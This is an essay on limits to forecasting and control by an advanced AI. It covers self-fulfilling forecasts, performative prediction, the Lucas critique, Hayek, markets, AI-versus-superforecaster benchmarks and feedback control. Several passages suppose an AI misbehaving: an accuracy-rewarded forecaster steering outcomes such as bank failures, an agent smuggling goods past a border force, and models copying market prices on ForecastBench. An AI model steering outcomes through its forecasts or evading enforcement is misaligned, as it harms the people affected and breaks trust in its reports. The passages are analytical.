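The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct forecast can exist even if everybody reacts to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls that year.

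Let R(p) be the outcome after a forecaster announces p. A forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the 1954 papers proved that such a forecast exists if R is bounded and continuous. Continuous means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proof is short when p and R(p) are shares between 0 and 1. R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, and it changes without jumps, so it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. The argument does not apply to a lamp wired to do the opposite of its forecast, because the lamp can only jump between on and off.

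Suppose a navigation service forecasts each morning the share p of drivers who will take a bridge rather than a tunnel. Fewer drivers take the bridge when they expect it to be more crowded, and the actual share is 0.9 − 0.6p. A forecast of 56.25% comes true when announced, because 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. A service that does not know the formula can approach this number by announcing each day the share it observed the day before. If it starts at 90%, its next forecasts are 36%, 68%, 49%, 61% and 54%. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the previous one and in the opposite direction, so after ten revisions the forecast is within about 0.2 percentage points of 56.25%.

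If drivers react more strongly, the actual share might be 1.2 − 1.5p, limited to between 0 and 1. A forecast of 48% is self-consistent, but daily revision moves away from it because each error is now 1.5 times the last. A service that starts at 50%, only two points too high, then announces 45%, 52.5%, 41%, 58%, 33%, 71%, 14% and 99%. After that it alternates between announcing 0%, which leads everyone to take the bridge, and 100%, which leads everyone to avoid it.

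The service can still find 48% by moving its forecast only a fifth of the way towards each day's outcome, which halves the error every day. It could also work out how drivers react to the forecast. A forecast of 50% led to an outcome of 45%, and a forecast of 45% led to 52.5%. If the relationship is a straight line, the service can calculate the 48% from those two mornings.

Palacio-Vera points out that real forecasters would need to know R itself, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Reactions can also depend on more than one number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy with many markets under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise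 well behaved.

There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. In a 1948 essay, Merton described a sound bank that collapses because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Whether a trusted forecaster announced that such a bank would survive or that it would fail, the forecast would come true, so the forecaster would in effect be choosing what happens to the bank.

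Palacio-Vera's own model separates "hermits", such as drivers, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", such as depositors, who do the same as others. If there are enough hermits, behaviour settles at a stable equilibrium as people learn from their mistaken expectations. The forecaster can then publish a correct forecast without knowing how widely people will believe it, provided a correct private forecast is possible. If everyone is a tracker, there may be no correct private forecast, because the outcome depends on what people come to expect. A public forecast that everyone believes can still be correct, since it creates the expectation that makes it true.

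### When people's reactions jump

Many reactions are not continuous. The city might waive the bridge toll when the forecast share of drivers taking the bridge is 50% or less, and 70% would then take it. If the forecast is higher, the city charges the toll and only 30% take the bridge. No forecast is correct in this case. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a real example from schools, where counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold.

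Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still be right on average if it can randomise. In the city with the toll, it could announce 50% on a random half of mornings and 50.01% on the rest. The average forecast and the average outcome would then both be almost exactly 50%.

Perdomo's guarantee covers much more than the overall average. Let x be what the forecaster knows in advance, such as the weather, p the forecast, and y the outcome. A critic chooses a test c(x, p) that gives some occasions more weight than others, for example rainy mornings with high forecasts. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p) · (y − p) is close to zero, meaning that the weighted errors nearly cancel. Perdomo shows how to pass every test in a large collection at once. In one suitable method, the forecaster records past errors and, where possible, announces a forecast for which the errors on similar past occasions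 cancel out. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n occasions, about as fast as in ordinary statistics, where forecasts do not affect outcomes.

Passing the tests does not make such forecasts useful. In the city with the toll, every forecast is wrong by about 20 percentage points. A critic who separated the mornings by their exact forecast would see that the bridge is busy when the forecast is 50% and quiet when it is 50.01%. Perdomo's method still passes because the tests in his examples treat nearly identical forecasts nearly alike. The result answers Morgenstern's claim mathematically, but it also shows that unbiased public forecasts can be nearly worthless.

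### Retraining a model that changes its own data

A performative prediction is one that changes the thing it predicts. Machine-learning systems make such predictions constantly, and their operators usually respond to the changed data by retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles down. They write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an observation z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces itself:

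PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. The self-consistent bridge forecasts are performatively stable.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly the world reacts. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data pin down the best model, and let β be a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if

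ε < γ/β.

For a forecaster that minimises squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be less than 1 to guarantee that retraining settles. The drivers who followed 0.9 − 0.6p had an ε of 0.6, and those who followed 1.2 − 1.5p had an ε of 1.5. If ε is at or above the limit, retraining can fail, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never settles.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an equivalent of cautious revision, in which retraining includes a penalty that slows the process and prevents large jumps between one model and the next. The survey also reports convergence results for neural networks. But these methods are designed only to produce a stable model, which may still be a bad one.

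### Accurate forecasts and bad outcomes

Another bank might have a 0.2 + 0.6p chance of failing this year after a trusted forecaster announces the probability p. Here ε is 0.6, so retraining converges. A first forecast of 90% becomes 74%, then 64%, and eventually 50%. The forecasts are then perfectly calibrated, since half of such banks fail. Yet their average squared error is 0.25, the worst score any fixed forecast can get here. A forecaster that always announced 0% would see 20% of the banks fail and have an average squared error of 0.2. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

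Always announcing 100% would also give an error of 0.2, because 80% of the banks would then fail. An agent rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forecast that saves most of the banks to the one that makes most of them fail. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a more extreme case, in which the probability of an event follows the forecast to within one percentage point. A calibrated forecaster can stay near 50% and explain none of the variation in outcomes, while one that announces 0% or 100% brings about the outcome it predicts 99% of the time.

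The incentive to steer also exists when reactions are weaker. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin, and the same numbers could describe a bank's loans. If the bank forecasts a neutral 50% chance of repayment, applicants with good records repay 70% of the time and applicants with bad records 30% of the time. The forecast affects the interest rate, so every ten-point change in the forecast moves the chance of repayment two points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, which are exactly right, and their average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecasts, which minimize that error, are 83% and 17%. Repayment rates are then about 77% and 23%, so both forecasts exaggerate, but the error falls to 0.183 because more extreme repayment rates are easier to predict. Applicants with bad records therefore default slightly more often than they would under accurate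 forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues prove, under conditions on the loss, that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε, which measures the model's influence on the data, is small. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain by steering outcomes. But a superintelligence that many people trusted would have a lot of influence. Its designers could reward it for good outcomes, such as fewer bank failures, instead of for accuracy. Steering would then be the purpose of the system, and the designers would have to say which outcomes they want.

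### When a policy changes the rules it relies on

An agent can also change people's behaviour through its actions, without announcing any forecast. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that, for this reason, the statistical models of his day could not predict the effects of new economic policies. The models treated the relationships between incomes, prices and spending as fixed. But a new policy can change those relationships, because they come from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect.

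Lucas's best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version of his model, output rises above its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected:

extra output = b × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has varied randomly around an average of 2% for years. In the records, output rises by half a point whenever inflation rises by a point. A government that relies on this pattern might hold inflation at 6% and expect two points of extra output, but the extra output disappears once people expect 6% inflation.

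In Lucas's model the government can change b as well. A seller who sees the price of his product rise has to guess whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. If the two sources of variation are equally large, his best guess is that half of an unexpected rise comes from demand for his product. If policy then triples the variance of the general price level, he attributes only a quarter of the rise to demand for his product and expands his output half as much as before.

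The same problem can affect any agent that learns from records of the world before it arrived. For example, data on how drivers behaved before a navigation service existed shows how they respond to traffic jams, but not how they respond to the service's advice.

Lucas thought that people could be predictable. He praised the short-term forecasts of the models he criticised, which forecasters kept accurate by adjusting the models as new data came in. He also thought that economists could predict responses to a policy that follows a stable rule, if the public understands it. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he concluded, "must take the latter into their confidence". An agent that relies on secrecy or keeps changing its methods would therefore find people's reactions harder to predict. How much a particular policy change alters behaviour has to be measured, and in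 some cases the effect may be small enough for the old model to remain useful.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Lucas's economist had good data about prices and incomes, but Hayek (1945), arguing against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, held that much of the knowledge an economy uses never reaches any central authority. This knowledge includes which machine is idle, which ship is about to sail half empty, and who could do a job better than the person doing it now. Only a few people know each fact, and it soon goes out of date. Official statistics omit such facts because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision.

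Prices allow people to act on such facts without knowing them. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has been lost. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarce, and they do not need to.

Hayek's argument is about information, so greater intelligence alone does not answer it. He accepted that a single mind with all the dispersed information might conceivably find the same solution as the market. A superintelligence with access to phones, cameras and company accounts would have far more of that information than any planning office in 1945. It could track individual ships and machines instead of averages. It could also learn what other people know from prices, as everyone else does.

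Some of the knowledge, however, does not exist until people act, so no sensor can record it beforehand. Hayek wrote that goods keep flowing because people adjust each day to circumstances not known the day before, as when one supplier steps in because another has failed to deliver. In a 1968 lecture he went further and called competition a discovery procedure. A commuter may not know how much she would pay for a ferry to avoid a long detour until her bridge closes and she has to choose. The agent could ask her in advance, but she might guess badly, or exaggerate if she thought her answer would affect the fare. It could estimate her choice from those of similar people, and for a large group the estimate might be good. The agent would find it much harder to predict which ferry companies would start up and what they would try.

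### Patterns that disappear when traders use them

In financial markets, other people are trying to profit from the same patterns as the agent. AI Impacts suggests modelling markets as "anti-inductive", because people look for patterns in prices and respond to them. If traders learn that a share always rises on Fridays, they will buy it on Thursday, and the Friday rise will shrink or vanish.

The agent's own trades have this effect too. Say a share sells for $100, and only the agent knows that it will be worth $110 next month. Every 100,000 shares the agent buys raise the price by $1, and for simplicity it pays the final price for all of them. If it buys q × 100,000 shares, its profit is

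q × (10 − q) × $100,000.

The agent's profit is largest when q is 5, at $2.5 million. Its purchases have then closed half of the gap between the price and the true value. If nine other traders know what the agent knows, and each of the ten buys the amount that maximizes its own profit, they push the price to about $109 and each makes only about $83,000.

The agent profits mainly from knowing what other traders do not. A superintelligence would probably find many patterns that people have missed, so a market that looks random to human traders might be partly predictable to it. But each pattern would weaken as the agent traded on it, and rivals could copy its trades. If other systems of similar ability were also trading, most of the patterns it could find would already be gone.

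### An opponent who tosses a coin

Some opponents have good reason to make themselves unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The agent wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability q and the agent shows heads with probability g, the agent's expected winnings are

(2g − 1)(2q − 1).

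An opponent who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 20 cents a round to an agent that always shows heads. When q is ½, the agent's average gain is zero whatever it does, so the opponent can guarantee breaking even on average by tossing the coin fairly. A good predictor can exploit any departure from this. People are bad at making up random sequences and tend to switch sides too often, so a superintelligence would probably beat someone who chose by instinct instead of tossing a coin.

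An agent can expect to profit from a game even when its opponent is unpredictable. Suppose the agent wants to smuggle goods either over a bridge, where a successful trip earns $3 million, or through a tunnel, where it earns $1 million. It earns nothing if it is caught, and the border force can guard only one route at a time. The border force's best strategy is to guard the bridge at random three-quarters of the time and the tunnel the rest of the time. The agent then expects to earn $750,000 by either route (a quarter of $3 million or three-quarters of $1 million), even though it cannot gain by trying to guess where the guards will be. A more intelligent agent might also find a third route that the border force has overlooked.

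Opponents of equal ability are also sometimes predictable. Chess players do not need to choose moves at random, because a strong move remains strong when the opponent expects it. People with common interests often try to be as predictable as possible, which is why they publish timetables, sign contracts and drive on the same side of the road.

### How regular are people's reactions?

Many reactions that look mysterious in theory are fairly regular in practice. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10% rise in the price of tobacco reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries. A government can use this figure without predicting what any particular smoker will do. Researchers can also measure how voters respond to polls, the problem that interested Simon. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues studied the bandwagon effect,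 in which voters move towards the leading party, and the underdog effect, in which they move towards a party that is behind. They link the bandwagon effect to quick, unreflective judgement and the underdog effect to concern for fairness. Because the effects oppose each other, the total effect of a poll may be smaller than either.

Forecasting how a whole society will change is harder. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted monthly trends in areas such as racial bias, with 86 teams forecasting a year of trends in the first. In both, the scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of ordinary people. Scientists did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. The tournaments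 did not test whether anyone could predict how people would react to a particular action, and their results do not show what a far more capable forecaster could do.

An agent that can experiment has a better way to learn about reactions. The navigation service could randomly announce 45% on some mornings and 55% on others, then compare how many drivers took the bridge. It would learn R directly, at least near those values, without knowing why any driver chose the bridge. It could also correct its forecasts as it went, which requires much less knowledge than predicting the reaction in advance.

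Experiments of this kind would make some announcements less accurate than the service could have made them, and drivers who noticed might stop believing the forecasts. R depends on how much drivers believe the forecast, so the experiment could change the reaction it was meant to measure. Results from small changes may also not hold for larger ones. Drivers who adjust smoothly to forecasts between 45% and 55% might react differently to a forecast of 95%, and the city might respond by closing the road.

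## Are the best human forecasters already near the limit?

Nobody can rerun an election or a war to see how often it comes out the same way, so forecasters have to rely on news, history and judgement. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This is a high standard, because by trained humans they mainly meant teams equipped with simple software.

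Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that such events have a high irreducible error, the error that remains when a forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. They attribute this error to randomness in the events themselves, and they think the best people are already close to it. On this view, the headroom, or gap between human skill at a task and the best skill physically possible, is almost zero. They contrast this with chess, where human limitations are so severe that programs have far surpassed people.

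The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to become vastly more capable within about ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper accepts that some error is irreducible but finds no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that people differ too much for there to be one such level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, and methods also improve. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters.

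This is a good argument against assuming that today's best forecasters are at the limit. But it doesn't show how far away the limit is, since people approaching a limit could also set a series of new records. The AI Futures Project concedes that the room left for improvement in forecasting may be small.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

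If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p equals q. The second term doesn't depend on p, so it is irreducible. When q is 0.3, this floor is 0.21. A forecast of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.22, so being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

A difference that small takes many questions to detect. The forecaster who answers 40% gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is three times in ten. If the questions are independent and all like this one, the perfect forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 of them. The difference can still be worth a lot of money. If a betting market sells contracts that pay $1 when the event happens, and the price is 40 cents, a trader who knows the chance is 30%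 makes an average of 10 cents per contract by selling them.

### The floor moves

The "true chance" in this formula depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a bill needs the vote of one undecided senator, and on public information it has a 30% chance of passing. A reporter talks to the senator's staff. Half the time she hears something that raises the chance to 55%, and half the time something that lowers it to 5%. Her floor is 0.2475 in the first case and 0.0475 in the second, for an average of 0.1475. Forecasters with only the public information have a floor of 0.21.

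New information lowers the average floor by the variance of q across the things the forecaster might learn, which here is 0.25², or 0.0625. For Laplace's intellect, q is always 0 or 1, so the floor is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis therefore requires both that the best human forecasters use their information almost perfectly and that AI systems will not have much better information. If the second claim is false, an AI system could outperform people even if the first is true.

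Some questions may seem unpredictable to human forecasters only because they lack time to read the available evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking a commercial forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered in five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. A human forecaster could have found the same material, but hardly anyone would have had time to read it all. But reading more public documents helps little with wars or coalition deals, because much of what decides them is known only to a few politicians or depends on choices they have not yet made.

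A commenter on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, defends their prediction by arguing that people change their behaviour when something gets in their way. That may well make the floor on forecasting error high, but it is as much of a problem for human forecasters as for AI, so it is no reason to think that people have reached that floor.

Nobody can measure q directly for an event that happens only once. We can observe one forecaster beating another, and if both had the same information, some of the loser's error was reducible. Showing that the winner has no reducible error left is much harder.

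### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting experts' long-term political forecasts and found that they did no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Sotala recounts this in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and reports that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein blamed the task, because they thought large-scale history was too complex to forecast. In their example, the 20th century would surely have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, but nobody can say how.

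Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, was more encouraging about shorter-term forecasts. Volunteers forecast whether events would happen by a given date, such as North Korea launching a new multistage missile or Greece leaving the European Union. The project named its best volunteers superforecasters. Few of them were experts in the subjects they were asked about. Tetlock used an older version of the Brier score that is twice as large as the one above, so his scores are halved here. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters' score was 0.125, compared with 0.185 for the other participants. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.035. The questions changed from year to year, so some of that fall may reflect easier questions.

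Superforecasters were at least as accurate 300 days ahead as the other participants were 100 days ahead. In a strongly chaotic system, nobody could triple the forecasting horizon just by thinking harder about the same measurements. So the other participants' forecasts must have been getting worse with time largely for reasons that better judgement could fix. The superforecasters also beat professional intelligence analysts, even though the analysts had access to classified data, which should have lowered the minimum error they could achieve.

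The project showed that most people, including many professionals, were well above the minimum possible error on questions about the coming months. It didn't establish how close the superforecasters were to that minimum, and it didn't test the decades-long forecasts that Kahneman and Klein had called impossible.

### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on forecasting events that haven't happened yet, so that no answer can be in their training data. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from templates applied to data series. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given month than its recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting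 websites. One of these was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

The AI systems are compared with 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024. Systems that joined later answered different questions, so the Institute adjusts every score for question difficulty. In October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation of them reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026.

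The systems reached parity a few months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The Institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting the hypothesis.

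Failing to reject equality is weak evidence of equality, especially when it takes hundreds of questions to detect differences in forecasting skill. The Institute notes that the margins of error overlap substantially and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction markets, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary ranking that used only the questions from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The second result is less relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because software has an obvious advantage at looking up how often a number has risen in the past.

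### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a more direct test, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers questions about events between January and May 2026. In this test, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picked for their past accuracy, forecast on 99 of these. The professionals could discuss the questions with one another, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

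Metaculus formed a team from the ten best bots. It chose them by their results on the questions that the professionals had not answered, so that luck on the shared questions could not put a bot on the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If b is the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the professionals gave, the bot team's score is

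100 × ln(b / h).

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
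| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. The newest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The score was −0.26, with a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams. Together these imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side.

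In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that when the bots won, they often won by more. The bot team was ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although there were few questions of each type. Individual professionals also did better than individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Adding weaker bots to the team made it worse, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08.

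Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, look similar. A bot was in first place on 20 August 2026, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are close, though he works with a company that makes one of the leading bots.

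### Copied prices

ForecastBench includes a market price with each question it takes from a prediction market, and that price is ten days old by the deadline. Some models have repeated the price as their forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who copied the displayed price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The Institute's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so nearly all of their gain over 50 on these questions came from the price, and they would have done better to copy it exactly.

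Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Copying the price from the day of the deadline would have scored 72.3, so copying is unlikely to explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters also saw the displayed price, and some of their written explanations refer to it.

Very few entries did this well. Dominus tested 527 of them and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, while none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters saw, but the scores use the price on the day of the deadline, which is more accurate, so probably somewhat fewer entries did worse than the price they saw. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, also found that leading models add almost nothing to the information in the price.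 The superforecasters added much more in the one round they took part in.

If AI systems get their accuracy mainly by copying prices that people have set, they will stop improving at about the level of those people. Because randomness in the events would not be the cause, the plateau would not show that the remaining error is irreducible.

### An old baseline and short horizons

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving machines with people who last competed in 2024. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, though the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better than individuals. The Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

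Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's comparisons, in which the professionals had until then always led by a large margin. Those professionals were competing live and could talk to one another. Most of that lead disappeared in the spring and summer results, so the age of the 2024 baseline can't fully explain parity.

The company also describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%. The market's estimate was in the low nineties, and the AI system's was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better than a 92% forecast would have earned, and one meeting is very little evidence.

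Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is more serious for anyone testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about geopolitical events. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and Metaculus asks about car deliveries and petrol prices as well as wars and elections. Alexander reads the evidence as showing that bots are very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. If so, an overall tie could hide a small human lead on geopolitical events.

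All of these tests also rely mostly on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Longer-range forecasts are harder to check. The system Alexander used gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would be halved by 2040, a competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. These forecasts are close, but they may all be based on the same published material. Even in 2040, a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7% was a good forecast. Alexander also asked both systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development. He did not accept their answers of 1% and 2.2%, partly because AI experts have in the past predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did.

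### What would count as a ceiling?

Parity doesn't show which side is right, because both expected it. AI systems should catch up with people and then stop improving if people are near the irreducible error, and should overtake them if they aren't. Parity is evidence against people who thought AI would take much longer to get this far, such as the statistician Nate Silver, who had guessed 10 to 15 years in a podcast not long before October 2025. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will, but the evidence so far is not enough to call it falsified.

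A clear and lasting AI lead over a live team of professionals, on geopolitical questions, would refute the prediction. With as much noise as in the spring comparison, a true lead of two points would need about 330 shared questions to reach two standard errors. That is more than three seasons' worth, and the summer scores were even noisier. Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would be meaningful. Two points is roughly what a forecaster loses on average by answering 40% when the chance is 30%. A difference of that size would matter to a trader, though it might not matter to a foreign minister.

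The professionals would also have to work without much help from AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of the field, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. If professionals come to rely on such assistants, they could keep up with the bots long after the bots had passed unaided people, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that people were already near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human teams only simple automated tools.

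A plateau would support them. If the bots' scores stayed near the professionals' for several years while the same models kept improving at mathematics, programming and other work, that would be hard to explain unless there was little left to gain. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. Two years may be too short, since models that rely on market prices could level off for the reason given above. The small change between spring and summer 2026 is not yet evidence of a plateau, because the margin of error is several times larger than the change.

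Mixing forecasts is a quicker way to check whether a market is already at the floor, because no mixture could improve on it if it were. Suppose a market price and an AI forecast are each typically ten points away from the true chance, and their errors are independent. Each has an expected Brier score 0.01 above the floor, but their average is only 0.005 above it because the errors partly cancel. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 prediction-market questions, yet a mixture of the two did better than the market alone.

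This is some evidence that market prices still contain reducible error, but when a test uses questions about the past, a system that searches the web can come across the answers. The Metaculus review gives this as a reason to doubt claims of parity based on such tests, and it reports that the same system's live trial, with 64 markets, was too small to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. The 2024 superforecasters also did better than the market on 57 market questions that have since resolved, with a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100. At least a sixth of the market's error on those questions was therefore probably reducible, though with so few questions, some of the gap could be luck.

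However, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about teams of professionals, which are harder to beat than a prediction market. A matching test would combine the professionals' forecasts with those of the best bots, on questions where both had the same information. If the combined forecasts were no better than the professionals' alone, season after season, that would be the most direct support yet for a limit near human skill, at least for events a few months away. A similar test for events ten years away would take ten years.

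## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

An agent that can't forecast ten years ahead may still get the result it wants by correcting its course along the way. Nobody can predict exactly how a broomstick will wobble on an open palm, but most people can learn to keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. This is feedback control, which means steering a system by repeatedly measuring it and correcting any deviation from a chosen state. Unlike a forecaster, a controller doesn't have to work out where the system will go, but it does have to notice drift soon enough to push the system back.

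In the 1980s NASA flew the X-29, a research aircraft so unstable that no pilot could have kept it in the air unaided. Its computers could not have predicted every gust on a flight, but they could control the aircraft without doing so by adjusting its control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

### Correcting an error that grows fivefold

Suppose the goal is to keep a ball on a mark, but the ball's distance from the mark grows fivefold at every step. If it starts 1 mm off and nobody touches it, it is 5 mm off after one step, 25 mm off after two, and almost 10 km off after ten.

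Now suppose an agent measures the ball's position at every step, with an error of at most 1 mm, and then pushes it. If x is the true distance from the mark and y is the measured distance, the agent pushes the ball back by 5y. The next distance is

5x − 5y = 5(x − y),

which is never more than 5 mm in either direction. This is as true of the millionth step as of the first, although the agent can't say in advance where within those 5 mm the ball will be.

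Delay makes control worse. If each measurement takes one more step to reach the agent, the agent has to work out where the ball is now from where it was. The 1 mm measurement error grows to 5 mm by the time the measurement arrives, and to 25 mm by the time the push takes effect. Every further step of delay multiplies the bound by five. So an agent can control a system for much longer than it can predict it, but its prediction horizon must be longer than its reaction time. Faster thinking shortens only the part of the delay spent thinking.

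The pushes must also be strong enough. An agent that can move the ball at most 20 mm per step can keep a ball that is 5 mm off from moving farther away, because 5 × 5 − 20 = 5. If a knock leaves the ball 6 mm off, the distance grows to 10 mm, then 30 mm, then 130 mm over the next three steps, even with full pushes.

### How much must the controller know?

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information that control requires. If errors grow by a factor of *a* at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits of measurement per step. For a factor of 5, that is about 2.32 bits.

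To see why, suppose the agent knows the ball's position only to within a 10 mm stretch. One step later, the ball could be anywhere in a 50 mm stretch. A message that picks out one fifth of this stretch brings the uncertainty back to 10 mm, and choosing among five messages takes log₂ 5 bits. Five messages are just enough if nothing else disturbs the ball, and with fewer the uncertainty grows forever.

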